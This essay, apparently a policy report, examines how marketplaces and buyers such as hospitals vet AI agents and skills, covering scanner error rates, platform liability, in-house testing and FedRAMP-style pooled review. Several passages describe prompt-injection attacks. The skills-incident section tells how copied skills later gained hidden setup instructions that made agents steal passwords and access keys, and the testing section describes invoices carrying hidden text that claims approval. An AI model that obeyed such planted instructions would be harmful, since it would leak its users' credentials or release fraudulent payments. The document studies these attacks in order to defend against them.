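Even at the favourable error rates, most warnings on a large registry would be false, because malicious skills are rare. An earlier study, which Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 160 in every 100,000. At the error rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would catch about 152 of the 160 malicious skills in a registry of 100,000. It would also flag 17.8% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 17,800. Fewer than 1% of the nearly 18,000 warnings would be correct.

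Running the scanner on the whole registry would cost only about $40 at the prices the study used. Checking the warnings would cost much more, because at 15 minutes each it would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Skill-vetter would do better, with around 6,300 false alarms, but only about 2% of its warnings would be right. Cisco's scanner would need a false alarm rate of about 0.15%, less than a hundredth of its rate in the test, for half its warnings to be right at the same sensitivity.

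The result depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. The next table holds the error rates of Cisco's scanner constant and varies only the share of skills that are malicious, using the counts from early 2026.

| Count used | Malicious per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 of 98,380 (the earlier study) | 160 | 152 | 8 | 17,800 | 0.8% |
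| 76 of 3,984 (Snyk) | 1,900 | 1,810 | 90 | 17,500 | 9% |
| 341 of 2,857 (Koi, during ClawHavoc) | 11,900 | 11,300 | 600 | 15,700 | 42% |

Blocking every flagged skill until someone has looked at it might be reasonable during an attack like ClawHavoc, but in a quieter month the same policy would block more than a hundred harmless skills for each malicious one.

Researchers can confirm only the malicious skills they find and have time to check, so these counts are best read as lower bounds. If some malicious skills remain unconfirmed, more of the warnings are right than the counts suggest. But researchers disagree about the confirmed cases too. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious, but judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear.

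The false alarm rate on a live registry may also be higher than in the test. Yang and colleagues had SkillSpector results for roughly 84,600 ClawHub skills, and it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. In their test, it flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills, depending on how they ran it. Unless ClawHub contains a lot of undiscovered malware, most of the skills it recommended against are at worst carelessly written.

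A scanner's usefulness depends heavily on the size of the marketplace. A scanner with a 17.8% false alarm rate would raise about 180 false alarms among the thousand or so agents, tools and connectors on AgentExchange, a business catalogue, and a small team could check those by hand. On ClawHub, which is much larger, the same scanner may raise more than reviewers could handle.

### Skills that turn harmful after approval

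Scanners check a skill as it is on the day of the scan, but an attacker can change it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one such case. In early July 2026, someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions. An agent that followed them would collect passwords and access keys from the machine it was running on and send them to the attacker.

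The instructions were in a secondary document, which the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start the tool. Someone who read just the main file would have seen a description of legitimate tasks.

The skills were among the most popular on skills.sh that month, and Zenity noticed them only on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then, the whole family of skills had more than 1.7 million recorded installs. That total includes repeat installs and combines several skills, so the number of victims is unknown and could be much smaller. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents, but Zenity's timeline draws on dated changes to the files and archived copies of the registry's pages.

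The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. An outside researcher and an Amazon scanner spotted the first in under two hours, and the same researcher spotted the second within an hour. The skills lasted three weeks after they turned malicious. This may be partly because the PyPI packages contained the password-stealing code themselves, while the skills only had instructions for the agent on where to get it.

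Removing the skills from the registry did not affect copies already installed, and Li and colleagues explain that the skill format has no way to recall them. They suggest tying a user's approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact files, so that any change requires a new approval. Users would then have to approve every update, including security fixes, and might soon start approving updates without reviewing them.

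A fingerprint covers only the skill's own files. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 relied on outside instructions that could change without warning. To control those instructions, someone has to either limit which websites the agent can reach or monitor what it does once installed.

Business catalogues can let through harmful changes made after approval too, since Salesforce lets new versions inherit an earlier approval. If the seller of the hospital's invoice agent were careless, or a criminal took over the seller's account, a harmful update could reach the hospital under the old approval.

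### Business catalogues

The scanner studies did not test the reviewers at Salesforce, Microsoft, Google or AWS. These operators check sellers more closely than ClawHub does, so they may well miss less, but the figures above don't measure the difference.

An older experiment shows how to measure the share of harmful products that screening misses. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues deliberately submitted 234 rule-breaking skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to the company's certification process. Alexa skills are small voice apps, not instruction packages for agents. Amazon rejected some at first but eventually certified all 234. The result is six years old and concerns a different kind of product, so it doesn't show how well AWS reviews agents today. But because the researchers knew how many rule-breaking skills they had submitted, they could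 calculate a miss rate. Studies that search a catalogue for harmful products can't do this because they don't know how many they have overlooked.

Incidents give some evidence about screening in business catalogues, but it is hard to interpret. In August 2025, attackers misused the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent in Salesforce's catalogue, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. These tokens let one program into another without a password. The Cloud Security Alliance said the attack may have affected more than 700 organisations. Google reported that Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, cancelled all the agent's active tokens on 20 August, and that Salesforce removed Drift from the catalogue. Salesforce (2025) attributed the incident to a compromise of the app's connection, not to a flaw in its own platform.

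In a similar case in June 2026, Salesforce disabled the connection to an app from Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking competitors, after noticing unusual activity that might have exposed customers' data (Salesforce, 2026). The trade publication Salesforce Ben compared the incident to the Drift breach and a 2025 breach involving the software company Gainsight.

Nobody has suggested that Salesloft or Klue meant any harm, so a search for malicious code would probably have found nothing wrong with their products. A review of how securely a seller stores its tokens is more relevant, although even a careful seller can pass and later have its tokens stolen. Unlike ClawHub, Salesforce could cut off copies already in use as well as stop new installations, because the apps reached customers' data through its platform.

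Incidents don't show how many harmful agents get past marketplace reviewers. A marketplace operator could find out by having an outside team submit agents with planted faults, such as an invoice agent that obeys instructions written on the invoices, and counting how many its reviewers approve. It could then publish the result.

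## What does a marketplace operator gain or lose by being strict?

An operator pays for stricter review, but most of the losses that the review prevents would have fallen on buyers. Its reputation still gives it some reason to be strict, probably enough for popular agents but too little for obscure ones. An operator can also misuse strict safety rules to keep out competitors.

### Fees, cloud use and a full catalogue

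Operators take a share of each sale. Salesforce takes 15% of AgentExchange sales, plus 30 cents if the customer pays by card, according to its *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?* Under Google Cloud's *Vendor Net Revenue Schedule* (2025), Google keeps 3% of a new deal worth less than $1 million and 1.5% of one worth $10 million or more. AWS charges the same rates for negotiated contracts. For sales at the listed price, it charges 3% for seller-hosted software and 20% for containers. Microsoft (2026) quotes 3% for new sales through resellers and 1.5% for renewals.

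| Sale of a $100,000 agent | Fee | Operator's income |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, paid by bank transfer | 15% | $15,000 |
| AWS, container at the listed price | 20% | $20,000 |
| AWS, seller-hosted agent at the listed price | 3% | $3,000 |
| Google, new contract | 3% | $3,000 |
| Microsoft, new sale through a reseller | 3% | $3,000 |

A 3% fee gives the cloud companies little reason to let a doubtful agent through. They have more to gain from hosting the agent after the sale. Google halves its 3% fee when a customer moves a product to Google Cloud from elsewhere as part of the deal, presumably because it expects to earn more from hosting the product than it gives up in fees. Google Cloud's guide for sellers requires every product in the marketplace to run primarily on Google's cloud. If the hospital's invoice agent ran there, Google could earn something each time the agent read an invoice.

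Many large customers have also committed to spending a set amount on Google Cloud, and marketplace purchases count towards it. Thomas puts the remaining total at more than $460 billion. A hospital with part of its commitment left to spend would find an agent in Google's marketplace effectively cheaper than the same agent elsewhere. The hospital would also find it harder to leave after a bad experience, so the threat of losing customers would put less pressure on the operator to be careful.

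Operators spend heavily to fill their catalogues. Thomas tells sellers that Google's sales staff are "incentivized to work with you" and announces a $750 million fund to help partners develop agents. Channel Dive reports that Salesforce put $50 million into funding and technical help when it merged its catalogues. A reviewer who fails an agent may be rejecting a product that colleagues spent months recruiting, so it matters who the reviewers report to, although none of this shows that salespeople influence the reviews.

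Marketplace operators also use trust to sell agents. Sinha and Schulz (2025), in *Scaling AI agents with Google Cloud Marketplace and Gemini Enterprise*, advertise "thousands of pre-vetted AI agents". Rejecting more agents would shrink that catalogue, but letting in harmful ones would make "pre-vetted" less believable. Most of the vetting they describe concerns compatibility: whether an agent works with Google's Gemini Enterprise app and uses the A2A protocol and Gemini, Google's AI model. Only agents with the "Google Cloud Ready" label get Google's fuller evaluation. A hospital could easily take "pre-vetted" to mean "safe". If buyers can't tell a demanding review from a light one, an operator can get much of the credit for strictness without reviewing agents strictly.

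Reputation works best when buyers notice the harm and blame the operator. The Drift breach was public, and a payment to a fraudster would come to light when the real supplier asked for its money. But buyers might never notice that a purchasing agent favours one supplier. User ratings may not expose it either, because fake reviews and fear of retaliation distort ratings on many platforms (Hua and Spier, 2024, *Holding Platforms Liable*).

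### When should a gatekeeper answer for someone else's misconduct?

If reputation isn't enough, the law could make operators pay for some of the harm. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when this makes sense, with accountants and lawyers in mind who could stop a client's fraud by refusing to help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, calls this gatekeeper liability. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which in plainer words are:

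- the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it
- the gatekeeper's own reasons to stop it are missing or too weak
- the gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go
- legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more questions and delays.

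An open registry like ClawHub easily meets Kraakman's condition about deterrence, because no one could have fined the anonymous ClawHavoc attackers without first finding them. His conditions about reliability and cost are much harder to meet. Scanners miss some malicious skills, attackers can publish on another registry, and checking every warning by hand would take thousands of hours while developers of harmless skills waited for clearance. Making a registry pay for every malicious skill it lists would therefore probably lead it to close or to block far too many skills. A narrower duty, such as removing a skill promptly once someone has shown that it steals passwords, fits Kraakman's conditions better.

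Business catalogues are even better suited to gatekeeping. The operator knows who its sellers are, has contracts with them, and lists few enough agents for people to test. It may also have leverage over sellers who go elsewhere, because an agent that needs data stored in Salesforce still has to connect to Salesforce, even if the hospital bought it directly from its maker. But ordinary penalties should deter these sellers more than they deter anonymous attackers, so there is less need for a gatekeeper, except where a seller is too small to pay for the harm it causes.

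Zittrain explains Kraakman's distinction between two kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, while a chaperone knows a client well enough to watch and influence its behaviour. An operator that scans a package once is a bouncer, but one that also hosts the agent could be a chaperone, and it would be reasonable to expect more of it.

Kraakman, however, was writing about misconduct, and an agent that pays the wrong invoice has usually made a mistake its seller never intended. For accidents, a more useful test is whether the party that could prevent the loss bears enough of it to make prevention worthwhile.

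### How much of the loss must the operator bear?

Suppose the operator could pay $50,000 for an extra review that tests the invoice agent with hostile invoices. One hospital uses the agent, and the review would cut the chance of the agent causing a $5 million loss from 4% to 1%. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, a saving of $150,000, or three times the cost of the review.

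An operator that bears 10% of losses, whether as compensation or lost business, would save only $15,000 by doing a $50,000 review, so it would decline. To break even, it would have to bear a third of losses, which would give it $50,000 of the $150,000 saving. Fees don't help much. At 3%, the operator would need nearly $1.7 million in sales of this agent to cover the review, and even at 15% it would need about $333,000.

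The hospital bears the other 90%, so the review would save it $135,000, and it should be willing to pay the operator $50,000 to do it. Kraakman (1998) points out in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of research on liability for other people's wrongs, that it matters little who is liable when everyone can pay damages and bargain easily. In practice, the hospital may not know that the agent is risky or be able to tell whether the operator reviewed it properly. The seller could pay instead, but a seller that would go bankrupt before paying $5 million doesn't bear the full loss either.

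Hua and Spier's economic model focuses on sellers that can't pay for the harm they cause. They assume that a platform has two types of seller, harmful and safe, and can't tell them apart. Harmful sellers make more money per sale but are more likely to cause harm. The platform can keep harmful sellers out by charging all sellers more, or it can pay for audits that find and block some of them.

Whether a higher charge works depends on how much the sellers can pay in damages. Take the invented numbers again, and suppose that a careless seller saves $30,000 per customer by skipping tests, which raises the chance of a $5 million loss from 1% to 4%. If sellers can pay at most $1 million in damages, the extra three percentage points cost the careless seller an expected $30,000, exactly what it saved. If they can pay more than that, carelessness makes a listing less profitable, and a higher charge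 drives careless sellers out first. If they can pay less, a higher charge drives out the careful sellers first, and the operator has to find the careless ones by auditing. In Hua and Spier's notation, the dividing line is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\alpha_b - \alpha_g}{\theta_b - \theta_g},$$

where $\alpha$ is a seller's gain from a sale, $\theta$ is the chance of harm, and $b$ and $g$ stand for the harmful and safe types.

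In the basic version of the model, users can't refuse individual dealings with sellers, as with advertisements on a social network. If sellers can pay little of the damages they owe and the platform isn't liable, the platform does no auditing. Making the platform liable for part of what sellers can't pay gives it a reason to audit, but making it liable for the full shortfall can lead it to audit too much, because it ignores the profits of the sellers it blocks.

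A hospital can refuse to buy an agent, and buyers who expect harm will pay less. The platform then earns less, so it has a reason to audit even without liability. If buyers can see how hard the platform audits and take all of the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and may do damage. If either condition fails, some liability helps.

Both conditions look doubtful for agent marketplaces. Without published pass marks, a hospital sees little of the effort behind a Microsoft or Google badge. The hospital also doesn't bear all the harm, since a supplier may wait months for its money and patients suffer if dialysis fluid doesn't arrive. Hua and Spier also find that when audits block some safe sellers by mistake, the platform has less reason to audit and the best level of liability is the same or higher. This could matter a lot if false alarm rates are like those of the skill scanners. Competition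 between platforms can lower the best level. These results about incentives rest on simple assumptions, so they don't establish what share an actual operator should bear.

Zennyo (2023) is less optimistic in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* In Zennyo's model, sellers choose how much to spend on safety, whereas Hua and Spier's main model takes each seller's type as given. Sellers spend less on safety when the platform pays part of the damages, so platform liability can leave buyers better or worse off. Zennyo finds that it is more likely to help buyers when the platform faces competition and less likely when the platform also sells its own products, as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce do.

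Liability can also discourage an operator from reviewing agents. Kraakman's 1998 survey explains that when companies are liable for their employees' wrongdoing, monitoring prevents some of it but also produces evidence against the company when something goes wrong anyway. Early internet law had a similar flaw. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe over a defamatory newsletter, treating it like a bookseller that doesn't read its stock. In 1995 another court held the service Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it had tried to screen its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the next year. One remedy in Kraakman's survey is to make a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, so that an operator would gain by reviewing carefully and keeping records.

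### When strictness keeps out rivals

An operator can also reject too many agents, and it may profit from doing so. To appear in the Gemini Enterprise app, an agent must use either Gemini or another company's model deployed through Google's agent platform. In its guide, Google also tells sellers to get its account or partner team to nominate them for a partner programme. If the invoice agent's maker runs its own model on its own servers, it would have to rebuild the agent or stay out of the app, no matter how accurately the agent matches invoices.

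Google's model rule and Salesforce's similar one make sense for safety, because they make it easier for the operator to screen traffic and notice a change of model. But Google's rule also directs spending on AI models to Google, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each reason influenced the company. The rule doesn't shut out rivals altogether, since Google features agents from Salesforce and Oracle, among others. It would be easier to defend as a safety measure if Google also accepted an outside model whose maker could show that it screens traffic equally well and gives notice of changes.

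In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse a closely related conflict, in which a user wants an AI agent to use their account on a platform and the platform objects. Their examples are the disputes between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping, and between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. The platform may want to protect its security and other users' privacy, but it may also want to protect its advertising or its own assistant.

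The model compares three arrangements. If the platform can always refuse an agent, agent makers and users invest too little, because the platform could block them after they have spent the money or demand a larger share of the gains. If users can always insist on access, agent makers invest more but spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and other people. Under the third arrangement, an agent certified as meeting a published standard gets protected access, which restrains the platform, but the platform can still refuse any agent that doesn't meet the standard.

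In a simulation loosely based on the shopping dispute, agent makers invested 47% of the ideal amount when the platform could always refuse, and 94% under certification. Certification cut the share of potential value lost from about 20% to 10%. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these numbers are not estimates for any real company. Nearly all the gain came from greater investment rather than lower risk. The simulation therefore supports certification mainly as a way to protect competition, and provides much less evidence about whether it would make agents safer.

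The model also does not settle who should certify agents. Zhang and Xu note that the platform knows its own systems best but could use safety requirements to raise rivals' costs, while a government body would have less reason to favour anyone but might update its rules too slowly. They consider the platform's own review acceptable for low-risk uses where the platform has little reason to exclude anyone. They favour independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents' makers.

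Their proposal would not require Google to list every certified agent, because it protects users' choice of agent but gives sellers no separate right to be listed. But its rules for refusals would suit a marketplace well. A platform would have to base each refusal on evidence, record the reason and allow an appeal. In an emergency, it could still suspend an agent immediately for a limited time. If Google refused the invoice agent, the seller would at least learn whether the agent had failed a security test or merely used the wrong model.

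Courts have faced the same problem with app stores. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, a federal judge in California accepted in 2021 that human review made iPhone apps safer, but thought Apple could have kept that review without being the only distributor. Apple still won on this point, and in 2023 an appeals court agreed that Epic hadn't proved a less restrictive arrangement would serve Apple's aims equally well. Google lost a similar case over Android apps. The judge's 2024 order let Google screen rival app stores for security, but Google would have to prove that any disputed requirement was strictly necessary. Epic and Google proposed changes to that order in November 2025. The operator of an agent marketplace could likewise review an agent while leaving the hospital free to get it elsewhere.

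### The operators' best case

The operator is still a reasonable choice for the first check. It sees every listing, so it can notice that five new sellers share a bank account or that one script appears in 40 skills. It also hears from many buyers. A hospital that finds one odd payment may blame a typing error, but an operator that gets the same complaint from six hospitals has good reason to suspect the agent.

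When an agent turns out to be dangerous, a marketplace operator can remove it from the catalogue for every buyer at once. An operator that controls the agent's connections can also cut off copies in use, as Salesforce did with Drift. Forty hospitals acting separately would each have to hear the news, understand it and find someone with the authority to switch the agent off, which might take the slowest of them weeks.

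Sellers also respond to pressure from an operator. A small company that would ignore one hospital's security questionnaire will usually fix its software within 60 days if it would otherwise be removed from AgentExchange. A cloud company that runs a marketplace earns far more from its customers than from a 3% fee on one agent, so it has little reason to protect a bad seller if it expects a scandal to affect those customers.

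The best argument for operators is that they can spread the cost of a review over all buyers. If 40 hospitals use the invoice agent and each faces the risk in the invented example, the same $50,000 review saves $6 million in expected losses. An operator that bears 10% of those losses now saves $600,000, and even one that bears 1% saves $60,000, which is more than the review costs. If each hospital commissioned its own review, they would spend $2 million in total to learn much the same thing.

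At a 10% share, the operator recovers the cost of a review only if the agent has at least four buyers. An agent with three buyers would go unreviewed, even though the review would save those three hospitals far more than it cost.

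## What can the buying institution check that no one else can?

A hospital that buys an invoice agent decides what the agent can access, how much it can pay and who reviews its work. Those decisions largely determine how much harm the agent can do. The marketplace's reviewers don't know them, so the hospital has to check them itself. It is much less able to examine the seller's code or the AI model, and if every hospital tried, they would mostly repeat one another's work.

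### What a listing review cannot know

A marketplace reviewer approves the same package whether a hospital lets the agent release payments or only propose them. The same permission can also allow different actions in different finance systems. A seller may ask for the role "accounts clerk", and the reviewer sees only that name. But at one hospital, the role may include the right to edit suppliers' bank details, because someone added it years ago to cover for a colleague on leave and never removed it. An agent with that role could change where a supplier's money goes and then release the payment. Finance departments usually give those two powers to different people to prevent this.

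The data an agent handles also vary between buyers. An invoice for a custom-made prosthesis may include the patient's name, and a hospital's accounts agent that processes it is then handling health information the hospital has a legal duty to protect. The hospital also knows which other agents it runs, such as the purchasing agent that creates the orders the accounts agent relies on.

### Tests before the agent can pay

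The hospital can start by testing the agent on old invoices. It gives the agent a copy of the finance system from some months ago, with no connection to the bank, and compares the agent's decisions with what the accounts staff did. Someone has to look into each disagreement, because the staff made mistakes too.

A small test of this kind proves little. If the agent mishandles a share $p$ of invoices, the chance that it gets through $n$ randomly chosen ones without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

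$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 invoices without an error, a hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. If it pays 5,000 invoices a month, as many as 50 of those payments could still be wrong. After 3,000 invoices without an error, that number falls to five.

Old invoices contain few attacks, so the hospital also needs to plant some in the test. It might include a duplicate invoice with one digit changed, a letter announcing a supplier's new bank account, and an invoice with hidden text saying that the finance director has approved it. A marketplace operator could run general versions of these tests for every buyer, but only the hospital can send an invoice just under its own approval threshold, or have its purchasing agent create a false order and then submit a matching invoice.

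Permissions are easier to test than judgement because the finance system either blocks an action or allows it. A member of the IT staff can sign in with the agent's account and try things the agent should never do, such as editing a supplier's bank details or paying more than the limit. This test would show within a few minutes that the "accounts clerk" role has too many permissions.

The staff who supervise the agent need testing as well. The hospital could slip 20 wrong payments into the approval queue over a month, each directed to an account the hospital owns, and count how many the clerks stop. If they stop 12, they catch about 60% of errors, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate. At that rate, if the agent gets 1% of 5,000 monthly invoices wrong, the clerks would stop 30 bad payments a month and release 20.

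Finally, the hospital should switch the agent off on an ordinary working day to check whether its access ends and how long the accounts staff take to find the unpaid invoices and resume paying them by hand. If that takes two weeks, the supplier of dialysis fluid may go unpaid during that time.

### Raising the limits in stages

An agent that passes can start by only proposing payments. The hospital might then let it pay established suppliers up to $2,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day, and raise the limits as its record improves. The finance system has to enforce these limits, because a cleverly written invoice might get the agent to ignore limits set in its own instructions.

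The most the hospital can lose depends on the daily limit and how often someone checks the payments. If someone compares the bank statement with genuine orders every morning, a fraudster who controls the agent can take about $20,000 before anyone notices, compared with about $420,000 over 21 working days if the check is monthly. A payment limit doesn't stop the agent from wrongly leaving invoices unpaid, so the hospital should also track how many pass their due date.

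These results go out of date when the seller or the model's maker changes something. The hospital can keep a fixed set of test invoices, including the hostile ones, and rerun it after every change it hears about. It should also rerun it on a schedule, because it won't hear about every change.

### How institutions approve agents in practice

Most of the formal steps happen in an administrator's console. Microsoft's guide to its Agent Store, the catalogue inside its Copilot assistant, tells administrators to look up an agent's publisher, the data it uses, the actions it can take, its known risks and its certification status. The administrator can then make the agent available to "just me" for testing, to chosen users or groups, or to the whole organisation, and can block or remove it later. Employees see an internal catalogue of the agents their IT department has approved.

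The guide says that all outside agents in the store have been through rigorous validation, which includes attestation and certification. But it also tells administrators to check whether an agent is attested or certified. The difference between the two matters to the hospital because Microsoft doesn't verify the answers in an attestation.

Employees can also build simple agents in Copilot and share them with colleagues or groups without going through this IT approval step, and the shared agents appear in the store. A clerk who builds an agent to sort supplier emails could share it with the whole accounts department before anyone in IT had looked at it.

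Many institutions send the seller a security questionnaire when they buy an agent from outside. AWS has tried to reduce the need for repeated questionnaires with Vendor Insights, a dashboard that shows buyers a seller's questionnaire answers, audit reports and live evidence from its AWS accounts. In AWS's example, a storage folder becomes public and the status of the seller's access control changes from "Compliant" to "Undetermined". The dashboard is better than a months-old questionnaire, but it covers how the seller runs its systems, not which invoices the agent pays.

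The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued nonbinding guidance for United States hospitals in September 2025. According to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Release Governance Frameworks*, practice remains inconsistent across healthcare, although some health systems already have their own rules.

The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers both clinical tools and administrative ones such as billing software. It recommends that a hospital name someone with technical expertise to lead its use of AI and keep its board informed. Before buying, the hospital should ask how the seller tested the tool and whether the seller will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own cases. During contract negotiations, the hospital and seller should settle who will monitor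 the tool afterwards. The hospital should also arrange to hear about model changes that might require an extra check.

The guidance suggests checking tools more often the closer they are to patient care, and only periodically if they just help with administrative tasks. Periodic checks would be too infrequent for an invoice agent that can make payments, because it could release thousands of them between checks. The potential harm from poor performance, which the guidance also raises, is a better basis for deciding how often to check this agent.

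It also recommends that hospitals reserve the right to audit a seller's compliance with the agreement on how it may use the hospital's data. Such a clause would help if the seller were training a model on the hospital's invoices. It might not entitle the hospital to the logs needed to explain a wrong payment, so the contract should separately require those logs and advance notice of model changes.

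In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. It recognises hospitals that adopt AI responsibly but doesn't certify the agents they buy.

### What the hospital is badly placed to check

Tests on a hospital's own invoices can miss faults that the code would reveal. An agent could handle 3,000 test invoices correctly and still have a fault that appears only when an invoice is in Swiss francs. A hospital that has never had such an invoice won't find the fault, but the seller, or an outside reviewer with access, could find it by reading the code.

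Contract terms help a buyer check an agent less than they seem to. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate an audit clause, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the seller's standard terms. Even a hospital with the right to inspect the code needs someone who can understand it, and the seller can't grant access to a model that belongs to another company.

Buying institutions also have little time to review agents. Microsoft calls separate reviews of each new agent a bottleneck and offers its Agent Store as the solution. The delays that software buyers reported to G2 make the bottleneck believable. A hospital's security staff also have to look after patient records, scanners and hundreds of ordinary programs.

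### Four hundred reviews of the same agent

Much of this work is the same for every buyer. Suppose 400 institutions buy the invoice agent and each spends 60 hours reviewing it, for a total of 24,000 hours. If they instead shared one 600-hour review and each spent 10 hours checking its own installation, the total would be 4,600 hours, or 81% less. The shared review would also go deeper, since it would have ten times as many hours as any separate review.

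The saving depends on how much of the work the buying institution must still do itself. Ten hours might be enough for an agent that only proposes payments. The tests described above would take longer. If replaying old invoices produced 150 disagreements and each took five minutes to resolve, resolving them alone would take 12.5 hours.

| Local hours per buyer | Total for 400 buyers, with a shared review | Saving compared with 24,000 hours | Buyers needed to break even |
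|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,600 | 81% | 12 |
| 30 | 12,600 | 48% | 20 |
| 50 | 20,600 | 14% | 60 |

A shared review has one serious drawback. If it misses a fault, every buyer misses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each 60-hour review has a 5% chance of finding some hidden fault and the shared 600-hour review has a 60% chance. Separate reviews would protect about 20 of the 400 buyers. The shared review would protect 240 on average, but in any one case it would protect either all 400 or none.

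Separate reviews are more useful if buyers tell each other what they find. At least one of 400 reviews would almost certainly find the fault, provided the reviewers don't all follow the same checklist and overlook the same things. One warning could then protect every buyer. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend something similar for harm that hospitals notice after installation. Hospitals would report it confidentially to an independent body, which would pass on the lessons without naming them. A shared review and a reporting channel would work well together, since the review saves hours and the reports can catch some of what it missed.

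Somebody still has to pay for the 600 hours, which cost $90,000 at $150 an hour, or $225 per buyer if all 400 contribute. But the first hospital to want the agent would have to pay the whole $90,000, while a 60-hour review of its own would cost $9,000, so each hospital would do better to wait for another to pay for the 600 hours.

### FedRAMP

The US government has pooled reviews of cloud software since 2011 and has run into this problem on a large scale. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an independent assessor examines a cloud service's security, and federal agencies reuse the result. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report from the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the principle as "do once, use many times".

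Agencies reused the assessments. By April 2023, 24 major agencies had 1,478 authorisations between them. FedRAMP had approved fewer than 350 services even by mid-2024 (FedRAMP, 2025), so on average more than four of these agencies were using each one.

Going first was expensive. A service that the scheme's central board didn't select needed an agency sponsor, and nearly all the estimates GAO collected of what sponsorship cost between 2020 and 2022 fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 across 27 services, or roughly $10 million in total. Five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time for sponsorship. Some providers complained that agencies wanted to use their service but not sponsor it, just as each of the invented hospitals would prefer to wait.

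Providers paid more, with eight of them reporting costs of between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These estimates aren't strictly comparable, because one provider counted only the assessor's fee while another included staff and the cost of rebuilding its systems. Better figures may follow, since FedRAMP admits in *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* that it has had "no insight" into what providers pay assessors, and proposes mandatory reporting of those payments. A small company selling one invoice agent could hardly afford even $300,000 unless many agencies were likely to buy it.

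The scheme was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorisation had taken more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and said that at the start of the 2025 fiscal year it was "a program operating in crisis". In August 2025 GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, said it had cut the time to about five weeks. That probably excludes the assessor's work, which took a median of 42 business days in the 12 assessments covered by *2026 FedRAMP Assessment*, the assessment firm Lazarus Alliance's account of its own cases. Authorisations rose from an average of under 50 a year to 144 in fiscal 2025.

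FedRAMP is moving to a new process called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on written descriptions. The assessment firm Schellman explains that FedRAMP certifies the service directly under 20x, so no agency has to sponsor it first. Certificates come in four classes, from A for entry level to D for the most sensitive uses. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 3 August 2026 as the opening date for Class A and 31 August for Classes B and C.

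Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certificate, comparable to the old "moderate" level, around the start of November. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, also counts seven Class A certificates and nearly 100 products that have begun the process, including some from Anthropic. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certificate from the pilot stage. The older process accepts new applicants until June 2027.

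When everyone depends on one reviewer, a delay there holds everyone up. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the programme received 26 complete submissions for its first pilot and finished reviewing only 13 in that phase, partly because demand was higher than expected. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 then kept its staff from meeting providers for six weeks. Agencies also don't always wait for FedRAMP authorisation. GAO found nine that reported using cloud services without it in early fiscal 2023.

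A buyer doesn't have to require a certificate from bidders. The Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a cloud vendor can win a contract without already holding a FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This gives a new seller a chance to find a customer before paying for an assessment.

FedRAMP also pools checks after approval. The 2026 rules require providers to report every quarter, give notice of significant changes, and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP also emails every certified service each quarter to check that someone answers. In July 2026, 652 services replied and 10 did not, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking those 10 certificates. A single agency would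 be unlikely to check 662 services this way.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work the scheme saves today. FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing reuse figures in July and says it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the services certified in its pilots.

FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) still requires each agency to complete its own authorisation for any system that uses a certified service. Under a May 2026 draft of the same rules, agencies had to rely on the shared assessment and could not add security requirements unless a senior official found a demonstrable need. They also had to configure the service's security settings themselves and read the provider's reports for changes that affected them.

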